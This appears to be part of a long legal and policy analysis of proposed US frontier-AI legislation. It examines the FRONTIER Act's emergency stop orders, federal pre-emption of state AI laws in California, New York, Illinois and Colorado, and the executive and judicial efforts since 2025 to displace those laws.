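The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also stop people from operating before it hears from them, but they get outside review much sooner. In an emergency, it can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether the emergency was real. The board has five days to answer and 60 days to decide the full appeal. Companies affected by an order that grounds an entire aircraft type, such as the one against the Boeing 737 MAX, can challenge it directly in a federal appeals court.

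Section 8 could adopt this early check by giving an independent panel with technical staff a week to decide only whether the danger was urgent enough to justify a provisional order. The panel might struggle with a new kind of model, but it could at least rerun the government's main test.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's emergency procedure, by contrast, the agency has to convince a judge before it can force a company to act, which protects companies from hasty officials. The commission must file a case in federal court and show that the product is "imminently hazardous", meaning that it presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can then order measures such as a seizure or a recall, including temporary ones while the case continues.

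Enforcement can be slow when an agency must seek a court order first. In December 1986 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted to bring such a case over all-terrain vehicles, which had killed hundreds of people. The government filed it about a year later, together with a settlement. That delay came before the case reached a judge, however, and federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when necessary.

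When a hosted model is helping an attacker, even a few hours could matter. It would be reasonable to let the Secretary stop the model at once and then require the department to seek a judge's approval within, say, 10 days. A mistaken order against the model that earns $10 billion a year would then cost about $270 million before the department had to go to court, compared with $1.2 billion under the current text.

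### Trahan's revision and the political debate

Representative Lori Trahan's November 2026 revision would let stricter state laws survive and would add orders that require a developer to make specific corrections. Her office's summary is dated November 19, and Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

Under the July text, the Secretary can only suspend or restrict activity, although an emergency order can describe a repair and the Secretary can keep the model offline until the developer makes it. This works well enough when the danger comes from the developer's own service, but badly if thieves have already copied the weights or an agent has broken into other companies' systems, because switching off the developer's copy won't undo the damage. Depending on how Trahan drafts it, a corrective order might require the developer to warn those companies, cancel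 stolen passwords or strengthen the barriers around its test systems.

Corrections can also be less disruptive than a shutdown, since people could keep using the model while the developer fixed it. But officials may choose the wrong fix, so the order should state the required result and let the developer propose another way to reach it. Trahan's text will also have to specify whether a developer can challenge a correction in court immediately, and whether its duty to maintain the correction ends when the order lapses.

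Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, wants it to go further on containment, meaning the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he proposed the addition after the Hugging Face attack. A standing containment requirement would have an advantage over a corrective order because it would apply before anything went wrong.

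The bill has supporters in both parties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte argues that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose office published the June letter questioning the order against Anthropic, also wants Congress to pass the bill. His support is consistent with the letter, because section 8 would both create a power to issue stop orders and restrict improvised ones. Outside Congress, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

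Public opposition to Obernolte and Trahan's wider AI package has centered on state pre-emption, and section 8 has attracted less attention. But the objections to the June order, including the fear of political misuse, also apply to section 8. The section partly addresses these objections with written findings, deadlines and court review. It does less to prevent a short, politically motivated stop, because the Secretary could end the stop before a court examined the reasons for it.

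Other legislators think the government should not wait for an emergency. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release, for 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the government missed its deadline. The review could delay every covered model by up to 60 days, while section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would affect only models that the Secretary considered an imminent danger.

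## How pre-emption clauses work and which state laws they would displace

A federal law on frontier models could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws completely, partly or not at all, depending mainly on how Congress words the pre-emption clause. House sponsors have put forward three versions of that clause since June 2026. A June discussion draft covered state laws on the development of AI models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers three narrower subjects, and Representative Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand.

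### Express, field and conflict pre-emption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, gives valid federal law priority over state law. A displaced state law usually stays on the books, but courts won't enforce it.

Express pre-emption occurs when a federal statute itself describes the state laws it overrides, and courts have to interpret that description. *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) was a suit against cigarette makers over a smoker's death. In 1965 Congress barred states from requiring any further "statement" about smoking and health in advertisements, and in 1969 it changed this to any "requirement or prohibition". The Supreme Court held that the 1965 wording did not bar damages suits, but that the 1969 wording barred claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. A duty that a jury enforces through damages can therefore count as a state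 "requirement", a word that also appears in the FRONTIER Act's clause.

Field pre-emption occurs when federal regulation of a subject leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Washington State wrote its own rules for tankers, including rules on crew training and accident reports. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down several of them because Congress had left those subjects to the federal government.

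Conflict pre-emption applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. The Supreme Court found the first kind of conflict, called impossibility, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Patients argued that makers of a generic drug should have strengthened its warning label, but federal law required the label to match the brand-name drug's. The Court held that federal law barred the patients' suits.

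Courts have often presumed that Congress doesn't mean to displace a state's traditional safety powers unless it makes that clear. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court did not apply the presumption to an express pre-emption clause, and lower courts disagree about whether this holds in injury suits. States defending their AI laws against an express clause might therefore be unable to rely on the presumption.

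### Floors, ceilings, sunsets and moratoriums

The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can require employers to pay more than the federal $7.25 an hour. The 1969 cigarette act set a ceiling for health warnings in advertisements, because states could not add to the federal ones. Congress is debating the same choice for data privacy, where Democrats have backed a floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*.

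A savings clause matters most when the main clause is broad. The SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill, would displace any state law that "relates to" it. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warns that this could override duties that judges have developed through case law, including those behind many data-breach suits. Congress can prevent that by displacing state laws only on a few named subjects, listing the laws it wants to keep, or both, as in the FRONTIER Act.

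If a pre-emption clause has a sunset, meaning a fixed date on which it expires, states probably won't have to pass their laws again after that date. The Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended a state's insolvency law, which took effect again once Congress repealed the federal act.

A moratorium is a temporary ban on state laws, usually without federal rules to replace them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state rules that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

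A moratorium relies on the same federal supremacy as any other pre-emption but is somewhat easier to challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting, because Congress can't give orders to state legislatures. A valid pre-emption clause has to regulate private parties. A moratorium's defenders could argue that it gives AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, which is how the Court in *Murphy* interpreted an older clause protecting airlines. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it also imposes federal duties on developers.

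### Why a federal safety rule sometimes defeats a damages claim

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The car had seat belts, but she sued Honda for not including an airbag. The federal rule for that model year required automatic restraints, such as airbags, in only some new cars. Geier seemed to have a strong answer to any pre-emption argument because, under the federal statute's savings clause, complying with a federal standard did not excuse a carmaker from common-law liability.

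In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four. It held that the savings clause protected her suit from the express pre-emption clause but not from the ordinary rules on conflict between state and federal law. The Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of safety devices, partly to avoid a public backlash against airbags. A state-law duty to put an airbag in every similar car would have obstructed that plan.

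In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court treated the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of a drug label as a minimum that state law could build on. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. She argued that the label should have given a stronger warning, and the manufacturer replied that the FDA had approved the label. The Court let her jury award stand because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval, and it had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change.

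These cases differ mainly in whether the federal agency had a reason for leaving companies a choice. *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) confirmed this. A federal rule let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats, and a passenger wearing only a lap belt died in a crash. The Supreme Court allowed the suit against Mazda because the choice between belts was not an important aim of the rule.

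In the airport attack described earlier, the developer cut its biological testing short. Suppose the FRONTIER Act were in force and the new Under Secretary of Commerce had required at least two weeks of testing. If the developer stopped after two weeks and the families argued that it should have tested for six, the case would resemble *Wyeth*, because the developer could have tested for longer without anyone's permission. But if the Under Secretary had considered requiring six weeks and rejected it because the delay would keep a useful model from people defending computer networks, the developer could cite *Geier*. The families' case might then depend on a short explanation that the agency published years earlier.

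A favorable report from an independent verification organization (IVO) alone probably would not block the suit. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that only action an agency takes under authority from Congress can determine whether federal law pre-empts a state claim, and an IVO is a private body.

Damages suits can survive even field pre-emption. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium had won $10 million in punitive damages. Federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety regulation, but the Supreme Court found no sign that Congress had meant to take away the usual state remedies.

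### The June draft

The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft would have preserved general laws and state authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment. The sponsors' summary, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, also lists "common law remedies" among what it would preserve.

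The clause would have barred new state laws and also stopped states from "continuing in effect" or enforcing existing ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes it only as a bar on new laws.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could have displaced the three state frontier laws. According to Tech Times, a document from Trahan's office contained the same conclusion, although it called the laws "federalized". It also listed two other California laws that would have lost force. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942 require watermarks on AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so the draft would have displaced some state rules without replacing them with similar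 federal ones.

The line between development and deployment would have been disputed in court. Suppose a state required chatbots to tell users in distress about a crisis line. One company might comply by changing its app, which is deployment. Another might have to retrain its model, and could argue that the state was regulating development. The law might then be pre-empted for the second company but not for the first.

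The draft's pre-emption would have ended after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time. This report is probably wrong, because the sponsors' summary mentions a sunset only under pre-emption. If the summary is right, states could have enforced their own laws again after three years while the federal duties continued.

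### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act replaced the broad reference to development with three subjects. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in a release that the change limits pre-emption to the catastrophic-risk issues the federal framework addresses. California's training-data law would survive section 9 because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

The three subjects, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text, are as follows:

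- Transparency, meaning a developer's disclosure of how it manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, and related facts about its models.
- Outside auditing and verification of a developer's work on catastrophic risks. This includes any requirement to obtain certification or approval before training or releasing a model, so a state licensing system for frontier models would fall too.
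- Reports to government about safety or security incidents and other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

A general duty of care is not on the list. Neither is a ban on releasing dangerous models, as long as the state doesn't require developers to get approval first.

Within these subjects, states could not adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and "new" has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean later than the federal act, which would leave earlier state laws in force, or additional to the federal duties, which would displace earlier state laws as well.

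States could point out that the June draft expressly covered laws "continuing in effect" and that section 9 doesn't. Developers would reply that the clause forbids states to "enforce" such requirements as well as to adopt them. They would also cite the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. All three are already enacted, so the clause would miss them if "new" referred only to time.

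The developers' reading is therefore more likely to be right, but a summary isn't part of the law, and some judges give little weight to anything outside the text. Congress could remove the doubt by replacing "new substantive obligations" with "obligations different from or in addition to" the federal ones. That wording would still raise a smaller question, which is whether it displaces state duties that merely repeat federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, which concerned similar wording, the Supreme Court let patients sue over breaches of state duties that matched federal requirements.

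The savings clause keeps generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on what state governments buy. The exception for state purchasing could matter more than it appears to, because California might be able to refuse to buy AI services from developers that had not passed an audit, even if it could no longer require audits by law. How well that worked would depend on how much a developer wanted the state's business.

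Section 9 would leave some developers with lighter duties than they have now. Suppose a frontier developer had $600 million in revenue last year but spent only $800 million on AI over the past 36 months. It counts as large in California, so it has to publish a safety framework. It would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act, whose spending threshold is $1 billion, so it would have no federal duty to publish one. Section 9 would probably also prevent California from requiring one.

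The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Read literally, the parts of section 9 that refer to catastrophic risk therefore don't stop a state from requiring safety disclosures about a small biology model below 10²⁶ operations. The incident-reporting part is broader because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. It could pre-empt a state law that made developers of medical AI report malfunctions, even though the FRONTIER Act would require no such reports. The state could respond that the heading of that part refers to "frontier AI", but headings carry less weight than the text below them.

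Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the act became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules, even though the federal ones had not yet begun. One supporter, quoted in a congressional press release archived on the website Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, which would be an easy change to make.

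The section also has no provision to restore state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no sunset and would last until Congress repealed it. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House called "unfixable", complained in December about a three-year term in the "Frontier AI Act". His complaint fits the June draft better than section 9.

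### Trahan's floor and who would apply it

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's November revision would make section 9 a floor, pre-empting only state laws less protective than the federal act. Only a summary is public so far, so the exact test for pre-emption is unknown.

Unless Congress gave the decision to someone else, judges would decide whether a state law was more protective. The question would usually come up when a state attorney general sued a developer and the developer argued that federal law had displaced the state rule. A developer could also sue first and ask a federal court to block enforcement. Courts in California and New York could reach different answers about nearly identical laws, and the Supreme Court might take years to settle the disagreement.

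Congress could give the decision to an agency instead. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state's protection is greater than the federal one. The Under Secretary could do the same for AI, and would probably be faster and more consistent than the courts. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration opposed to state regulation could use the power to void state laws one by one.

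Without such a power, courts would give the Under Secretary's opinion much less weight. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's declaration that its approval of a label displaced state claims, partly because the agency had not asked the states for comments first.

Whoever decides whether a state law is weaker will need to know whether to compare it with the federal law as a whole or provision by provision. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, so California's deadline is weaker. But California's framework rule is more protective in its coverage, because it applies to the company with $600 million in revenue that the federal rule misses. If a judge compared the two laws as wholes, the higher federal penalties and the audits might make SB 53 look weaker, and all of it could be pre-empted. A provision-by-provision comparison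 would be fairer to the states, since it would keep California's wider coverage and displace only its slower deadline.

It is not always obvious whether a state law protects the public more or less than a federal one. For example, a state might require developers to publish detailed results of their biological tests. That would help outside scientists find weaknesses in a company's safeguards, but it could also help attackers find them. A judge would have little basis for deciding whether such a law was more or less protective than a federal rule that allowed redactions.

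Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has proposed an alternative, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts between federal and state law to ordinary conflict pre-emption. Judges would not have to decide which law was more protective, but they would still have to decide what counts as a conflict. That can be uncertain, as the four dissenters in *Geier* show.

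### Four state rules under the three clauses

The table applies the three clauses to an SB 1047-style duty of reasonable care, SB 53's disclosure rules, SB 315's audits and an ordinary negligence suit. Answers marked "Text" are settled by the clause's wording. The answers for Trahan's revision are all inferred from accounts of her summary and assume that she keeps the July text's three subjects and savings clause.

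| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care, as in SB 1047 | Displaced for training; unclear for release (inference) | Not a covered subject (text); probably survives a conflict challenge (inference) | Survives (inference) |
| SB 53's disclosure rules | Probably displaced (inference) | Covered subject (text); probably displaced, depending on "new" (inference) | Stricter provisions survive, weaker ones fall (inference) |
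| SB 315's audits | Probably displaced (inference) | Covered subject (text); probably displaced, depending on "new" (inference) | Survive where they go beyond the federal audit (inference) |
| Ordinary negligence suit | Not displaced by the clause (text); could still fail if it conflicts with a federal rule (inference) | Not displaced by the clause (text); could still fail if it conflicts with a federal rule (inference) | Same as section 9 (inference) |

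If a state passed SB 1047 today, the June draft would pre-empt the duties that applied before training, because they plainly regulate development. The ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model concerns deployment, which the draft leaves to the states, but a developer would argue that the ban also regulates development because it could comply only by building the model differently.

Section 9 would split the same law differently, probably pre-empting its requirements for a published safety protocol, an annual audit and 72-hour incident reports. The duty of reasonable care, the release ban and the shutdown requirement would remain, because none of them is about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. They include the provisions that developers opposed most strongly in 2024.

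A developer could still argue that these parts obstruct the federal act, but the state has the better argument, because Congress would have listed the subjects it wanted to take over and left out the one these parts cover, and the federal benchmark wouldn't bind developers. The developer could cite remarks like those of Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act and praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. It could also argue that a state release ban would upset the balance of benefits and risks that IVOs are supposed to assess.

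The sponsors name SB 53 as a target, but section 9 might not displace all of it. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers aren't a covered subject. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act has no such protections, so the state ones would become more important. California could also argue that its requirement to comply with a published framework isn't a disclosure rule. That argument is weaker, because state law requires the framework, and without the duty to publish it there may be nothing left to comply with.

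For most large developers, the annual audit in Illinois's SB 315 may or may not survive under a floor. It is much like the FRONTIER Act's audit, neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker, and the accounts of Trahan's summary don't cover state rules that are only as strong as the federal one. The Illinois audit should survive for a developer that Illinois counts as large but the FRONTIER Act doesn't, because that developer would face no federal audit.

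The families in the airport case could still sue for negligence under every version. Their main claim is that the developer should have tested for longer, and a developer's own testing isn't one of section 9's subjects. A claim that the developer should have warned the public about its test results is closer to disclosure, which is one of those subjects, but the savings clause protects it because negligence law applies to everyone. Pre-emption would be more likely if judges created a duty to warn that applied only to AI developers, because a developer could then argue that the duty targeted the industry. Congress could answer that argument by adding the June draft's reference to common-law remedies to section 9.

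## Attempts since 2025 to displace state AI laws

Congress has not passed any of the pre-emption clauses proposed since 2025. Republicans failed twice that year to attach one to a larger bill, so President Trump turned to executive orders, lawsuits and funding threats. None of these can displace a state law without action by a court or Congress. The table lists the main attempts in order.

| Date | Attempt | Legal means | Result |
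|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Budget bill | Senate removed it |
| November to December 2025 | New attempt to block enforcement of state AI laws | Defense authorization bill | Left out of the final bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | President's control of federal agencies | Displaces no state law by itself |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | No statute so far |
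| April 2026 | Federal challenge to Colorado's AI Act | Equal Protection Clause | State replaced the act before any ruling |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Sponsors split it into smaller bills |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Claimed conflict with federal law | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | House bill | Still in committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

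### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, so Republicans wouldn't have needed any Democratic votes. But Senate rules let any senator object to a provision that has no real effect on the budget. The Senate's version therefore would have applied the ban only to states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband funds.

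On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition to pre-emption, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the ban, also voted to remove it. He and Senator Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but she abandoned it the day before the vote. AP describes her as instrumental in defeating the plan.

In November, Republicans again circulated language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress left it out of the final bill, which Trump signed in December.

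### What Executive Order 14365 could do

On December 11, 2025, a week before he signed the defense bill, Trump issued Executive Order 14365. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

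AP later wrote that Trump had signed the order "to block states from crafting their own regulations", which describes its purpose better than its effect. Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state AI laws stay in force until a court or Congress displaces them.

A president can override state law only if the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty gives him the power. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to obey, because neither a treaty nor Congress had authorized the order.

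Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued within days of the order that no statute gives the President power over state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Neil Chilson, a Republican former FTC official who spoke favorably of the White House's later proposals, likewise said in May that pre-emption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

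The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), tells it to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are pre-empted by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. Pre-emption is a weak argument against the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because no federal regulation yet covers their subject.

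Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* expected the Commerce Department to identify a state law and refer it to the task force before the task force acted. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce was supposed to publish its list of state laws by March 11 and still hadn't done so in late April. By then the Justice Department had already joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

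The missing list mattered more for the FCC. After Commerce published it, the FCC was supposed to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This provision came closer than any other in the order to threatening laws like SB 53. But the FCC's authority comes from statutes about communication by wire and radio, and the agency would have to convince a court that those statutes cover a developer's safety reports.

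The administration had more success with its letter against Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before a White House office told the state's Senate majority leader on February 12 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. The letter could succeed without legal force because Utah's legislators were free to drop the bill.

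### The threat to withhold broadband funds

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program in 2021 to expand internet access. The order threatens only the program's "non-deployment" funds, the money a state has left for other purposes after paying for its networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says Commerce will withhold this money from any state whose AI laws conflict with national policy. This puts pressure on states but does not pre-empt their laws, since a state could keep its law and lose the money.

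Withholding federal funds to pressure states over their AI laws may be unlawful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress must also authorize the conditions, and in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the President couldn't withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without that authorization.

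The government can reply that the 2021 act gives Commerce some discretion over how states spend the remaining money. But the act doesn't mention AI, and five months before the order, the Senate removed a provision linking the same program to state AI laws. That rejection didn't change the law, but it makes it harder to argue that Commerce already had the power.

### Whether state AI laws burden interstate commerce

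The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this a rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that states can't discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The rule is the most promising constitutional argument for companies that object to having different rules in different states, but the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder to win with that argument.

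That case concerned a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. Pork producers argued that a state can't control what businesses do outside its borders, and that they couldn't easily keep California's pork separate from everyone else's. The Court unanimously rejected a general rule against state laws that have large effects elsewhere but don't favor local businesses.

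AI developers make a similar argument. In its suit against Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI pointed out that it is a Nevada company based in Palo Alto, with no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. It objected that Colorado was regulating work done entirely in other states. After *Ross*, that objection is unlikely to defeat a law that regulates only products used in the state. A state that tried to regulate the training of a model nobody used there would have a weaker case, unless the developer was based in the state, as OpenAI and Anthropic are in California.

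Under an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices in *Ross* thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought judges couldn't weigh financial costs against a moral objection to cruelty. A frontier AI law is meant to protect lives and property, and courts may find those benefits easier to compare with its costs. That could help a challenger get past the first stage, but publishing a safety framework costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. A ban on releasing a model, like the one in SB 1047, would be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

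### Colorado replaces its law before a ruling

Colorado's AI Act, SB24-205, was the only state law that the executive order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The 2024 act required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It did not address catastrophic misuse, but it became the first test of whether the administration could remove a state AI law through the courts.

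xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. Besides its Commerce Clause claim, it argued that the act violated free speech and equal protection and was unconstitutionally vague, because it left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for the state's attorney general to define by regulation.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes its complaint as making an equal protection claim and attacking the act's disclosure rules as compelled speech. But the department's announcement mentions only equal protection (Justice Department, 2026). Cooper and colleagues describe the complaint the same way and note that it did not mention effects on other states. So the department used neither the commerce argument nor the pre-emption argument from its own memo in what Proskauer's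 *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes as apparently the first federal challenge to a state AI law since the order.

The choice may have been partly procedural, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join existing lawsuits about race or sex discrimination under the Equal Protection Clause. The department said that holding companies responsible for unintended differences between groups would force them to discriminate to even out the results. It also objected to an exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

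The first claim could have consequences well beyond AI, because federal employment law also restricts some practices with unintended discriminatory effects. Neither claim would help the government against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which don't regulate how models treat different groups.

No court decided whether either claim was right. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that gave xAI more time to ask for an injunction while Colorado finished its regulations or replaced the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, alleged violations would bring no penalties until two weeks after a ruling on that request.

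Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, but Polis and the state's attorney general had both criticized the 2024 act before xAI sued, and lawmakers had already postponed it. Officials who supported the law might have kept fighting the lawsuit.

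California defended AB 2013, its training-data disclosure law, after xAI sued over it in December 2025. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The judge did not rule that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. xAI appealed, and the two sides' briefs were due in May and July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). There appears to be no decision on the appeal yet.

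The California case matters more for frontier developers than the Colorado one because SB 53, like AB 2013, makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. If the appeals court found that AB 2013 violated free speech, developers could try the same argument against SB 53's required safety framework. California could answer that a safety framework concerns public safety more directly than a list of training data does.

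### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The executive order gave the FTC until March 11, 2026, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs". On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, treated a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had signed a replacement for its law seven weeks before the vote.

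The claimed legal basis is the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices. The argument is that a state law requiring a company's model to give false answers would force the company to deceive its customers. Federal law would override the state law in such a conflict. But changing how a model scores loan applications doesn't deceive anyone unless the company misdescribes what the model does. A lender could follow both laws by explaining the adjustment.

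EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That claim is too sweeping if it covers formal regulations, because a valid federal regulation can displace a state rule that conflicts with it. The objection is much stronger against a policy statement, which only announces how an agency reads the law and doesn't bind companies or states. Under *Wyeth* and *Merck*, the pre-emption cases discussed earlier, a court would look for federal law that actually conflicts with the state law and wouldn't have to accept the FTC's opinion that there is a conflict. The federal appeals court in Washington recognized in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985) that the FTC Act leaves room for state consumer protection law.

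Even a final statement would have little effect on the frontier laws, because they require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which doesn't change how a model answers questions. A state duty of reasonable care might be more affected if it led a developer to block accurate answers about pathogens. But refusing to answer differs from giving a false answer, and developers already block such answers voluntarily.

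### From the White House framework to the House bills

The executive order also asked White House advisers to recommend legislation, the only route that could displace state laws directly. Their framework, published on March 20, 2026, proposed that Congress override state laws it considered too burdensome and said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to AP. States would have kept general laws against fraud and control over where data centers are built and over their own use of AI.

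House Republican leaders endorsed the framework the same day. Representative Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat told AP that a federal law on these lines could affect Republican states too, by overriding parts of Texas's AI law, which had passed with bipartisan support.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act similarly separated "development" from other AI activity but added binding duties for the largest developers. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept pre-emption only alongside "the strongest possible federal standard" and called the draft an opening bid. She also defended the draft's three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject.

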